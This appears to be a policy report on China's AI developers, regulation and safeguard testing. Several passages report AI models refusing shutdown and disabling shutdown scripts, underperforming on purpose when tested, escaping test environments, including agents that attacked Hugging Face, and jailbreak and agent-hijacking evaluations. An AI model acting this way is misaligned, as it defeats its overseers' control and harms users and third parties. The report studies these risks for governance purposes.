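# Risks from Lightly Regulated AI in China and What International Engagement Could Do About Them

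## Who builds advanced AI in China, and who oversees it?

China has the world's second most capable artificial intelligence (AI) industry, after the United States. Its companies build general-purpose models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text, code and images and can then answer questions, write software and do some office work. The strongest Chinese models trail the best American ones by roughly half a year. Anyone can download most of them for free, so people outside China use them too, and how Chinese companies and officials handle testing and supervision affects other countries.

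Several ministries, a standards committee and a group of state-backed institutes share oversight of advanced AI in China, and no single body is responsible for all of it. The Chinese word they use for "safety" has a broader meaning than the English word.

### The developers

Some of the leading developers are large technology companies with money and customers from other businesses. Alibaba, the online retailer, is also China's leading cloud provider. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) reports that Alibaba's Qwen models became the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, in September 2025. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, runs a chatbot with about 380 million monthly users, according to *China's AI runs on American chips*, an explainer from the non-profit 80,000 Hours. Tencent, which owns WeChat, has the Yuanbao chatbot.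 The search company Baidu builds the ERNIE models, now at version 5.0. The phone maker Xiaomi has joined the field with a model of around a trillion parameters, the internal numbers that a model adjusts as it learns.

The others are startups. DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund in Hangzhou, made Chinese AI famous in January 2025. Its R1 model came close to the best American systems at a claimed training cost of $6 million, and the American chip company Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues learned that the Chinese state now owns part of DeepSeek (*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, 2026). Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, released Kimi K3 shortly before that conference and has since released K3.1 Pro. Zhipu, also called Z.ai, is a spin-off from Tsinghua University that makes the GLM models,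 including the recent GLM-5.3. MiniMax is another startup of the same generation.

Sources differ on how many Chinese AI companies count as leading. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), assesses seven and leaves out ByteDance and Xiaomi. Meinhardt and colleagues found more than a dozen organisations that release powerful models, while *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens in China. The field may be shrinking, since Graylin saw far fewer models on the conference floor than the hundred or more of the year before. The number matters because a regulator can deal with three companies through direct contact, but not with thirty.

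### Why most of them release open weights

A model has open weights when its developer releases the trained parameters, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. A student can run one of Alibaba's small Qwen models on a laptop without an internet connection, so Alibaba won't see what she asks.

Chinese developers release open models mostly for commercial reasons. Downloads bring a startup attention, investors and recruits, and a company short of chips struggles to serve many users while it trains its next model, as Tech Policy Press pointed out in August 2026. Alibaba hopes that people who build on Qwen will go on to rent its cloud. Baidu's chief executive used to argue for closed models, but the company changed course in June 2025 under pressure from free rivals. Researchers also want the respect of their peers abroad. The strategy has earned little so far. By 80,000 Hours' figures,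 China's six leading AI companies together take in about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

Officials have encouraged openness since the 2017 national AI plan, though Meinhardt and colleagues found that the state mainly created favourable conditions and seldom subsidised open-weight developers directly. Lab heads told Graylin that nobody in government was pressing them to close their models. That may be changing, as the commerce ministry proposed on 16 October 2026 to require licences to export the most advanced models. The draft exempts technology that is already public and promises quick approval for open-source releases (The Straits Times, *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, 2026).

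A company that runs a model on its own servers can add safeguards, which are measures that block harmful use or make the model refuse harmful requests. For example, a chatbot should decline to write a letter that would trick pensioners out of their bank details. A jailbreak is an input that gets past the safeguards, for instance by asking for the same letter as a prop in a detective story. The risks are greater with AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps with little human input. An agent that books a holiday by searching for flights, filling in forms and paying could use the same tools to look for weak passwords if instructed to.

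### How far they trail the American frontier

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. The research institute Epoch AI combines scores from dozens of tests into a single index, and finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models reached the same scores an average of seven months later, with lags ranging from four to 14 months. Lawfare reported that a joint American and British evaluation of Kimi K3 found a similar lag of about six months.

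These figures probably understate China's lag a little. Epoch AI dates models by their public release, but Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese laboratories tend to publish quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to the American lead for this reason, which would make it about nine months.

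Some shorter estimates measure different gaps. Epoch AI also found a four-month gap since January 2026, but between open-weight and closed models from any country. According to NDTV, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models, estimated that leading Chinese open models lag by four to seven months on cyber tasks.

The gap between Chinese and American models is harder to interpret as a percentage than in months. Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance shortfall of Chinese models at 6 percent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, the state-run China Daily put it at around 3 percent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Yet in late November, Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model on the Artificial Analysis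 index, scored 47 points to 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, a shortfall of 28 percent, based on the scores in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. New American models account for part of the difference, and Artificial Analysis had also changed its method in a way that lowered Chinese models' standing slightly. But percentages also depend heavily on which tests are included, and a small gap can correspond to a long delay if scores near the top are hard to raise. Months are more useful to anyone worried about danger, because they give a rough idea of when an ability that first appears in an American model will appear in a Chinese one.

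The lag may now be growing. Tom's Hardware reported that it could reach nine months, and the two reasons it gave concern Chinese companies' access to foreign chips and to the outputs of American models.

### The shortage of compute

Compute is the chips and processing time that developers need to train and run AI models. Every chatbot reply briefly uses an expensive chip, and training a large model occupies thousands of them for weeks or months.

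The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on how capability has risen with compute in the past, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months, or a little over three months per doubling of compute, according to the reasoning set out in ChinaTalk. Epoch AI observes a lead only about half as long, and the institute attributes the difference of about six and a half months to distillation.

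Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. A shop might collect ten thousand good answers to customers' questions from a large model and use them to teach a small, cheap one to answer in the same way. CNAS (2026) stresses that much distillation is legitimate, since developers routinely make smaller versions of their own models this way and OpenAI has sold tools for it. The dispute is over Chinese companies that distill American models without permission. Several of China's leading laboratories deny that they owe their progress to distillation. The figure of six and a half months rests on thin evidence, chiefly DeepSeek's published experiments with R1. Chinese engineers have also made real gains in efficiency, but ChinaTalk doubts that these explain much of the catching up, since American laboratories can copy them and have more chips to use in looking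 for their own.

Compute is scarce largely because of American export controls on advanced chips. Practitioners in Shanghai told Graylin that Huawei's AI chips are about two generations behind the international leaders, and that Chinese developers still train their best models mainly on Nvidia hardware, which they rent through partners outside China. The United States has since tightened the rules on these rentals, and Zhipu has reportedly delayed its releases as a result. As of October 2026, the largest training runs behind released Chinese models used roughly 2×10^25 operations, a fifth of the 10^26 at which China's draft export controls would apply, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Many Chinese laboratories save compute with a design that activates only a small part of a very large model for each task.

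China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, argues that advanced chips and memory are the binding limit and that cheap power cannot replace them. Chinese laboratories also have small staffs, with DeepSeek employing about a twentieth as many people as Anthropic at the end of 2025. Several Chinese developers told Graylin that laboratories short of resources are more likely to skimp on safety testing. Their claim is plausible, though they have an interest in making it because they want the chips.

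### The agencies and institutes

Five government bodies matter most for what follows:

- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator of AI services for the public. It keeps a register of them and requires a security assessment before launch.
- TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, writes technical AI standards and the AI Safety Governance Framework, a catalogue of risks and recommended responses. Version 3.0 came out in September 2026, as Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that works on AI safety, reported.
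- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology promotes the industry's growth and works on its technical standards.
- The Ministry of Science and Technology steers public research, and joined the commerce ministry in drafting the new export controls.
- The Ministry of Commerce controls what technology may leave the country. After it reviewed Meta's purchase of Manus, a Chinese startup that had moved to Singapore, the national planning agency led a security review that undid the deal.

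State-backed institutes advise, run tests and meet foreigners. China's counterpart to UK AISI and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a network rather than a single body. The network, called the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), appeared at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) calls its emergence pivotal for China's governance of frontier AI. The Shanghai AI Laboratory builds its own models and runs OpenCompass, a large system for testing models. Institutes at Tsinghua University and in Beijing work on international standards and on which risks to test for. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) contributes industry research and standards.

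Some of this work is critical of Chinese companies. One state-affiliated think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. But the institutes lack power. Triolo, one of Graylin's co-authors, found little public evidence that even the Shanghai laboratory, perhaps the strongest of them technically, can demand access to a company's model before release, or that its findings automatically influence official approval. The laboratory also develops its own models, so it would be judging its competitors.

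### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. It can describe a machine that will not injure its user, a network that keeps out intruders, or a society free of unrest. Translators have to choose one English word each time, which can mislead readers. An American who reads "AI safety" in a translated Chinese document may think of bioweapons or of loss of control, where an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop or correct it. The official who wrote the document may have had forbidden political content in mind. Remler notes that the 2025 version of TC260's framework listed "challenges to existing social order" among its safety risks.

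Observers disagree about how far the official meaning of "safety" has widened. Graylin's contacts near the regulators said that in practice it meant security and control of information, with little attention to catastrophic misuse. Triolo, who attended the same conference, thought the emphasis was beginning to shift. In September 2026, Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had flagged both loss of control and biological risks. Graylin's contacts and Triolo could both be right, because officials can add new dangers to their list while most of their staff continue to police content. Negotiators should therefore name the danger they mean instead of relying on the word "safety".

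### Three sources of danger

Remler distinguishes harm the Chinese party-state causes by using AI from harm that follows as Chinese models spread around the world, "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". The distinction is useful, but the second kind of harm can arise either because China has no rule against it or because nobody enforces the rule, and these causes call for different remedies.

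A company can lawfully create a danger that no rule covers. If no authority requires developers to check whether a new model would help someone make a pathogen, a company in a hurry may skip the check, even if more careful companies still run it. Chinese officials could close such a gap by writing a rule, and foreign experts could help by sharing tests or draft rules.

Even where rules exist, they may not be enforced. A developer might submit one version of a model for assessment and put another online, or city officials might be lenient with a company they are proud of. Local leaders have some reason for leniency because, according to Graylin, their superiors judge them on jobs, the tax base, innovation and social stability. More rules would do little to solve this problem, but inspectors, penalties and independent testing might help.

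Neither remedy can prevent harm that the state intends. Stricter Chinese regulation offers no protection when the authorities use AI for censorship, surveillance or military advantage. It may even strengthen their control, because the register and security assessments that could identify a dangerous model also help them control models' output. Remler, writing about threats to American national security, considers the risks that stem from the political system the most serious, but he grants that any capable system without adequate safeguards poses some risks, whoever built it. OpenAI's agents carried out the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face after escaping from a test environment. When an American model refused to help with the defence, Hugging Face turned to Zhipu's GLM-5.2.

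## How much does China regulate AI, and what is left uncovered?

China regulates public chatbots more closely than the United States does. A company has to satisfy the authorities before it launches one, and the rules on what the model may tell its users are strict. But the officials who wrote those rules were mainly concerned with harmful content, and few binding rules deal with the most extreme dangers, such as a model that could help someone make a weapon or one that escapes its operators' control.

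### What a chatbot goes through before launch

A company that wants to build a chatbot for the Chinese public has its first duty before it trains anything. In April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other institutions issued measures that require companies, universities and research institutes to set up ethics committees, which review AI projects before they go ahead. The draft had asked for committees only "where conditions permit", but the final text dropped that phrase, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). A company may hire an outside centre to do the review. Some high-risk projects need a second review by experts, which the same centre may not carry out. How demanding the reviews turn out to be depends on standards that two government institutes were still planning that spring.

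A national standard from April 2025, GB/T 45654-2025, sets out what providers should check at each stage, from collecting training data to monitoring the finished service. It covers 31 kinds of risk, including forbidden content, discrimination and unreliable answers. The standard is formally only a recommendation, but *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that it spells out how to meet the binding rules. A startup that ignored it would therefore risk breaking them. An earlier version from February 2024 required providers to have at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of the answers they sampled had to be acceptable. They also needed a set of questions that the model should answer, and it could refuse no more than 5 percent of them, so a chatbot could not pass by declining to discuss China at all.

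The binding rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) brought into force in August 2023. Under Article 17, a service that could sway public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and go on an official register. This covers almost any chatbot open to the public. The provider must also file its algorithm with the CAC, a duty that dates from 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms. The filing states the algorithm's type and purpose and includes the provider's own risk assessment.

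Article 4 requires the chatbot's answers to uphold "core socialist values", avoid discrimination and respect people's rights. In tests that the Jamestown Foundation reviews in *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, leading Chinese models refuse or evade questions about Tiananmen, Xinjiang, Taiwan and Xi Jinping, or repeat the official line. Since September 2025 the startup has also had to label what its model generates. A synthetic video, for example, needs a visible notice and a hidden mark in the file's data.

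If the startup now gives its chatbot a warm personality and a long memory, so that lonely users come back every evening, the chatbot falls under rules on human-like services that took effect on 15 July 2026. The rules apply to services that offer continuous emotional interaction and exempt everyday tools such as tutoring bots. The company must step in when a user seems suicidal and contact a guardian or emergency contact. It needs a parent's consent for users under 14 and may not offer a virtual girlfriend or boyfriend to minors. Concordia AI found that the CAC had softened several requirements since the December 2025 draft, including one for a human to take over the conversation in a crisis, but had strengthened the protection of children.

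If the startup breaks the 2023 measures, officials can warn it, criticise it publicly, order it to fix the problem and, in serious cases, suspend the service. Fines come from other laws, such as those on cybersecurity and personal data. The power to delay a launch probably matters more to a young company. In 2023, Chinese companies held back their chatbots for months while the CAC finished the measures, and several released major products soon after the rules took effect, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

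Chinese officials can also act quickly without a new law. In early 2026 OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent with wide access to its user's computer, spread through Chinese companies and local governments. The industry ministry's vulnerability database issued a warning on 5 February, and the national computer emergency centre, CNCERT, followed in mid-March. TC260 then drafted a guide to installing, using and removing the agent safely, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Central regulators also restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies. The authorities therefore have more control than a list of Chinese laws would show, at least over dangers they have noticed.

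### What the rules leave out

Most of these duties begin when a company offers a service to the public in mainland China. The 2023 measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. If the Hangzhou startup kept its best model inside the company to write code, or sold it only to customers in Brazil, the measures would not require a security assessment for the CAC. The exemption for internal use matters because a model can do damage before its release, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face during a test. The new ethics committees do cover internal projects, but each company can appoint its own committee.

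No Chinese rule yet requires a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model could materially help with serious harm such as a biological attack. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the existing rules mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems, and they urge regulators to add tests for catastrophic risk. They also see the numerical pass marks in the chatbot standard as a sign that regulators would accept limits based on capability. That seems optimistic, because a pass mark for acceptable answers measures how a model responds to questions, and a model could score well while knowing a great deal about pathogens.

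Companies have promised to do some of this testing voluntarily. Seventeen of them, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments in December 2024 under a state-backed industry alliance, and a revised version in July 2025 also covered the misuse of AI in "frontier fields". But a Concordia AI survey of 13 Chinese developers found that only three had published results of risk evaluations. DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks, but has not released the results. Three Chinese companies, MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI, also promised at the 2024 Seoul AI summit to publish safety frameworks, but none has. Western companies have a mixed record too, since eight of the 20 signatories worldwide failed to keep that promise.

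State testers are slowly moving in the same direction. In February 2026 CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry, added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields to its safety benchmark. Concordia AI noted that the tests CAICT announced for the first half of the year covered only part of that list. CAICT also publishes its results without naming the models, so a buyer in another country can't tell which ones did badly.

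Reporting duties have a similar gap. If an AI agent seriously damaged a computer network, China's general rules on cybersecurity incidents would require its operator to tell the authorities within hours. But if a model hid its abilities from testers or disabled the script meant to shut it down, without harming a network, no rule would clearly require the company to report it. TC260 issued guidelines for AI emergencies in September 2025, with ten categories of incident and four levels of severity, but they are advisory and, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, do not explicitly address frontier risks.

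China also lacks independent audits. Anthropic has called for outside monitors to work inside AI companies, but The Standard reports that China has not proposed this. China relies instead on duties for developers, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing. The security assessments let someone other than the developer reject a chatbot, but the state is not a disinterested judge of Chinese AI. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang has pointed out that the state makes the policy and also invests in, buys from, supplies and regulates the companies.

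### Three versions of a framework that binds nobody

Foreign experts who write about Chinese AI safety often cite TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, which creates no legal duties. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) still considers it a useful guide to how Chinese experts think about AI risks and a possible preview of future standards and regulations, partly because the CAC guides the work.

TC260 published version 1.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024. Most of it concerned flaws in the technology, such as biased data, and harm from its use, such as deepfakes. It also contained a short passage on the distant future, in which AI might obtain resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control.

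Version 2.0, a year later, was more practical. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares the first version to a declaration and the second, which has over 30 measures for different stages of a system's life, to an instruction manual. For example, developers should be able to restore an earlier version of a model, and operators should keep logs. TC260 made preventing loss of control one of the framework's governing principles. It also warned of losing control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, which models learn in training.

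TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), released on 14 September, treats loss of control as a current problem, whereas earlier versions treated it as a distant one. A box in the document describes models that refused to shut down and disabled the shutdown script, others that deliberately performed worse when they detected a test, and some that broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores. In the preface, TC260 adds that AI has begun to improve itself, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction go beyond human control. These are striking statements for a body under the main Chinese regulator. But TC260 attributes the incidents to industry reports and names no company, so they provide little evidence about what happens in Chinese laboratories.

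The new version also treats agents and robots as separate sources of risk. An appendix on agents asks organisations to give each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, have a person approve high-risk actions, and cancel the agent's credentials when they retire it. A commentary in the South Korean outlet OhmyNews, *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, compares this to managing staff from hiring to departure. Another appendix grades risks on five levels.

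Some of the additions have little to do with what "safety" means in English. TC260 lists foreign export controls as a risk to the AI supply chain, and the Framework also covers threats to state ideology. Its opening principles give equal weight to development and security, then call innovation the "first priority". The binding 2023 measures also pair development with security, and Graham Webster, writing for Tech Policy Press, traces the pairing to a 2014 statement by Xi. He argues that Chinese officials accept that the two aims can conflict but insist on having both.

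The Framework will matter more if TC260 turns it into standards. In March 2026 the committee set up a working group on AI safety under Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. By May the group was discussing 16 proposed national standards, according to *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026) by the consultancy Trivium China. The standard most worth watching is a mandatory one on the safety of AI agents, which China has begun to draft. It would build on a May 2026 policy in which the CAC, the national planning agency and the industry ministry named "operational loss of control" as a risk and told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. Brian Tse, head of Concordia AI, told Reuters that the standard would be the first of its kind in the world.

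### What officials say about extreme risks

At the World AI Conference in July 2026, Xi Jinping called for constant refinement of the measures against loss of control over AI, along with laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes him. MIRI is an American institute that favours international limits on AI, so it has reason to look for encouraging statements. But Xi had asked for much the same at a Politburo session in April 2025, which suggests a settled position.

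The CAC was more specific on 1 September 2026, when Wang Lihong, a senior official in its cybersecurity bureau, listed five dangers. Wang told reporters that advanced models had broken out of test environments and gained access to real systems outside, and that this showed the risk of losing control. Wang also mentioned biology and genetics. According to *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack*, in the state-run Global Times, Wang spoke of lower barriers to entering these fields and of breaches of research ethics. That account doesn't mention weapons or epidemics, so Concordia AI's newsletter read the remark too broadly when it treated it as an official warning about AI and biological risk. The Framework is clearer about biological risk. Wang's fifth danger was "technological hegemony", meaning export controls and misleading foreign tests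 of Chinese models.

Two weeks later, a foreign ministry spokesperson said that governments should promptly strengthen safeguards to stop AI from getting out of control. The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, had just written that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. Officials clearly take the cyber threat seriously, but much of the threat they describe comes from American laboratories, and it is less clear that they expect the same from Chinese ones. According to AI Safety in China, in late 2025 CAICT ranked loss of control linked to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term.

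### The missing AI law

A general AI law could make addressing these concerns a legal duty. The National People's Congress, China's legislature, put AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but no official draft has appeared, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*.

Legal scholars have written several drafts of their own. A group led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences proposes a dedicated AI regulator and licences for high-risk activities. Its spring 2026 outline for a fourth version would require developers to guard against catastrophes caused by loss of control. Scholars associated with the China University of Political Science and Law want warning systems for extreme risks and rules on who is responsible for those risks. In April 2026 a group at Nanjing University released a much shorter, 13-page draft that would set out principles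 and leave the details to later regulations. More expert drafts had appeared by October.

It would be unwise to count on any of them soon. Two articles in state media in April 2026 argued that the technology changes too quickly for a unified law. Chinese legislators have so far preferred to add AI clauses to existing laws. When they revised the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, they included language on monitoring AI risks, but Concordia AI found that this language created no new binding obligations for developers.

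### How China compares with Europe and the United States

The European Union's AI Act is stricter than Chinese law on dangerous capabilities. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, and the largest Chinese models exceed that figure. A developer that offers such a model in Europe must evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Most companies can show they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which covers chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The code also has developers plan for at least one level of capability their models have not yet reached.

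California and New York rely on disclosure and do not approve models before launch. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks and to follow it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is nearly identical but allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations, compared with $1 million in California. The California law applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so it would not cover the largest known Chinese models even if their developers did business in the state.

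American states also regulate particular uses of AI, though China's rules are sometimes stricter. Illinois has barred AI systems from providing therapy since August 2025. California law requires companion chatbots to have safeguards for suicidal users and to remind children that they are talking to a machine, but unlike China, it does not ban virtual partners for minors.

The United States has the fewest binding rules. An executive order of June 2026 began setting up a classified process for testing models' cyber abilities, but the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls the process "voluntary, contested, and incomplete". No single federal body clearly decides who evaluates models or whether a company may release one.

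| | China | European Union | California and New York | US federal government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official clearance before a public chatbot launches | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Voluntary | Required for the most capable models | Developers publish and follow their own plans | Voluntary, with a focus on cyber |
| Reports of serious AI incidents | General cybersecurity rules and non-binding AI guidelines | Within two days for the gravest cases, under the code | Within 24 hours for imminent danger in California, 72 hours in New York | No general duty |
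| Political limits on a model's answers | Strict | None comparable | None comparable | None comparable |

### Is China leading the world in AI governance?

"China is leading the world in AI governance: other countries must engage", an opinion article published in *Nature* in late 2025, argued that China's commitment to regulation qualified it to lead internationally, and that other governments should support WAICO, the international organisation China had proposed. Alex Colville wrote a response for the China Media Project, a research group.

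Colville's team used an old trick to get DeepSeek's R1 and an Alibaba model to explain how to make fentanyl and anthrax, while OpenAI closed the team's accounts after a single attempt. Colville argued that Chinese models do worse, even though China regulates AI much more than the United States does, because Beijing sees AI above all as a way to raise China's standing. The 2017 national plan listed international status first among the benefits of AI, and an official commentary on version 2.0 of the Framework recommended it as a way to "gain international trust" and help Chinese AI expand abroad. He also doubted that local officials would put safety before growth. China has several standards for self-driving cars, yet a test vehicle from a company planning a fleet of 70,000 ran over two pedestrians in Hunan.

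China has more binding rules for public AI services than most countries, as the *Nature* article says, and the chatbot delays of 2023 show that companies take them seriously. But Colville is more convincing on whether those rules make the models safe, which is the question that matters most abroad. American companies built stronger safeguards with hardly any law to compel them, so counting regulations is a poor way to rank countries. His results suggest weak enforcement as well as missing rules. The 2023 measures already forbid illegal content, which presumably includes a recipe for fentanyl, even in English.

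His argument about motives is less convincing. Carmakers accept crash tests partly because they want to sell cars abroad, and the tests still save lives. Chinese officials who want foreign customers to trust Chinese AI have a similar reason to make it trustworthy, provided that customers can check. Colville wrote that Xi's public support for open-source AI made a reversal impossible, but the export licences that the commerce ministry proposed in October 2026 suggest that officials have left themselves more room to change course. His article predates version 3.0 of the Framework and the work on a mandatory standard for agents, but neither answers his main point until companies have to pass a test.

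### Treating AI like an earthquake

Zhang and colleagues propose to close much of the gap through China's existing system for handling disasters. The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. They take this to mean that the authorities are seriously considering AI catastrophes involving dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. The list alone may not support that reading, since an "AI security incident" could also be an outage or a wave of fake news, but it does give officials a recognised reason to prepare.

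Zhang and colleagues' central proposal is that Chinese regulators make frontier safety policies compulsory for frontier developers, along with the evaluations these policies depend on. Western companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI already have them. A company uses such a policy to set out in advance how it will test its models, which abilities would count as dangerous and what it will do if it finds them. For example, it might promise to withhold any model that can guide an amateur through growing a pathogen until its filters reliably block such requests.

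Chinese law divides an emergency into four phases, and the policies fit mainly into the first two. In the prevention phase, companies would set their thresholds, agree on safeguards and open a channel to the authorities. In the monitoring phase, they would test models regularly and watch for suspicious requests, and the owners of large computing centres would watch for AI systems copying themselves without permission. If something went wrong, the company would restrict access to the model and report the incident, and computing centres could cut off the hardware. In the recovery phase, investigators would look for the causes without assigning blame, and companies would rehearse for the next emergency.

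In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework that Chinese developers could use as a template. It covers cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control, and sets "yellow lines", which call for extra protection, and "red lines", which can halt a model's development or release. If China made such policies compulsory, they would resemble the rules in Europe and California, making it easier for foreigners to compare what Chinese and Western companies promise.

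The plan's success would depend on who sets the thresholds and who checks the tests. A company that writes its own policy can set the thresholds too high or weaken its commitments later. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, which Zhang and colleagues cite as a reason to put such policies into law. No-blame investigations may be hard to arrange in China, where local leaders have reason to keep accidents quiet. A company also can't restrict access to a model once others have downloaded its weights.

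## How well are Chinese models protected against misuse?

Chinese models generally refuse fewer dangerous requests than the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The gap has probably narrowed since early 2025 for openly malicious requests, but two of the strongest Chinese models of 2026 helped develop cyberattacks when nobody stated a harmful purpose. No Chinese rule requires developers to test for dangerous capabilities, so most of the evidence comes from foreign governments and Chinese institutes, and little from the companies.

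The simplest test is to ask a model for something harmful, such as code for stealing passwords, and count how often it refuses. Testers then repeat the requests with a jailbreak to see whether the model still refuses. They also test AI agents for hijacking, where malicious instructions hidden in an email or document make the agent act against its user. A hijacked office assistant could send its user's passwords to a stranger. Weak refusals mainly help malicious users harm other people, whereas hijacking endangers the user. A company in Brazil that builds a product on a Chinese model has reason to worry about both.

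### DeepSeek in 2025

Soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on it. All 50 worked, and R1 gave instructions for cybercrime and recipes for chemical mixtures (Fortune, 2025). Other leading models resisted at least some of the prompts.

In September 2025 CAISI, the American government's testing body, published a larger comparison of three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528 and the newer V3.1) with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). R1-0528 was the most secure of the DeepSeek models, yet it complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

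On average, agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their task. In CAISI's simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on their users' login details. The jailbreak figures are easier to interpret than this ratio, which could mean 12 percent against 1 percent or 96 percent against 8 percent.

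DeepSeek has since released much stronger models. CAISI (2026) evaluated one of them, V4 Pro, in April, but measured only its capabilities and cost, so the evaluation doesn't show whether DeepSeek has fixed the problem.

### Zhipu and Moonshot in 2026

The most detailed recent test of a Chinese model's safeguards is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026). CAISI judged that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. The model's safeguards were much better than R1's in some respects but still weak in others.

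CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them. It still refused most when CAISI added the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and the jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed.

The result was very different when the harmful purpose was missing. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks in which it had to act as an agent and develop an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. The tasks used real flaws in the engine that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. CAISI counted how many messages each model completed before it began to refuse, up to a limit of 300, and GLM-5.2 never refused.

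GLM-5.2 answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail, though it answered fewer than the other Chinese models in the test. CAISI scored whether the models answered and how much detail they gave, but not whether the answers were correct, so the results don't show how useful GLM-5.2's answers would be to someone making a pathogen.

GLM-5.2 did best against hijacking. CAISI tried 31 publicly available attacks through emails, calendar events and documents, and none succeeded. CAISI then used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones.

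For these comparisons, CAISI ran a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2 on its own servers but tested the American models with all the safeguards of their public versions, including separate programs that screen for dangerous content. The figures therefore describe what people get when they install GLM-5.2 themselves. They may understate the protection of Zhipu's own service, which may have similar filters, and CAISI warns that tests of that service could give different results. The figures also don't show how well an American model would do without its filters.

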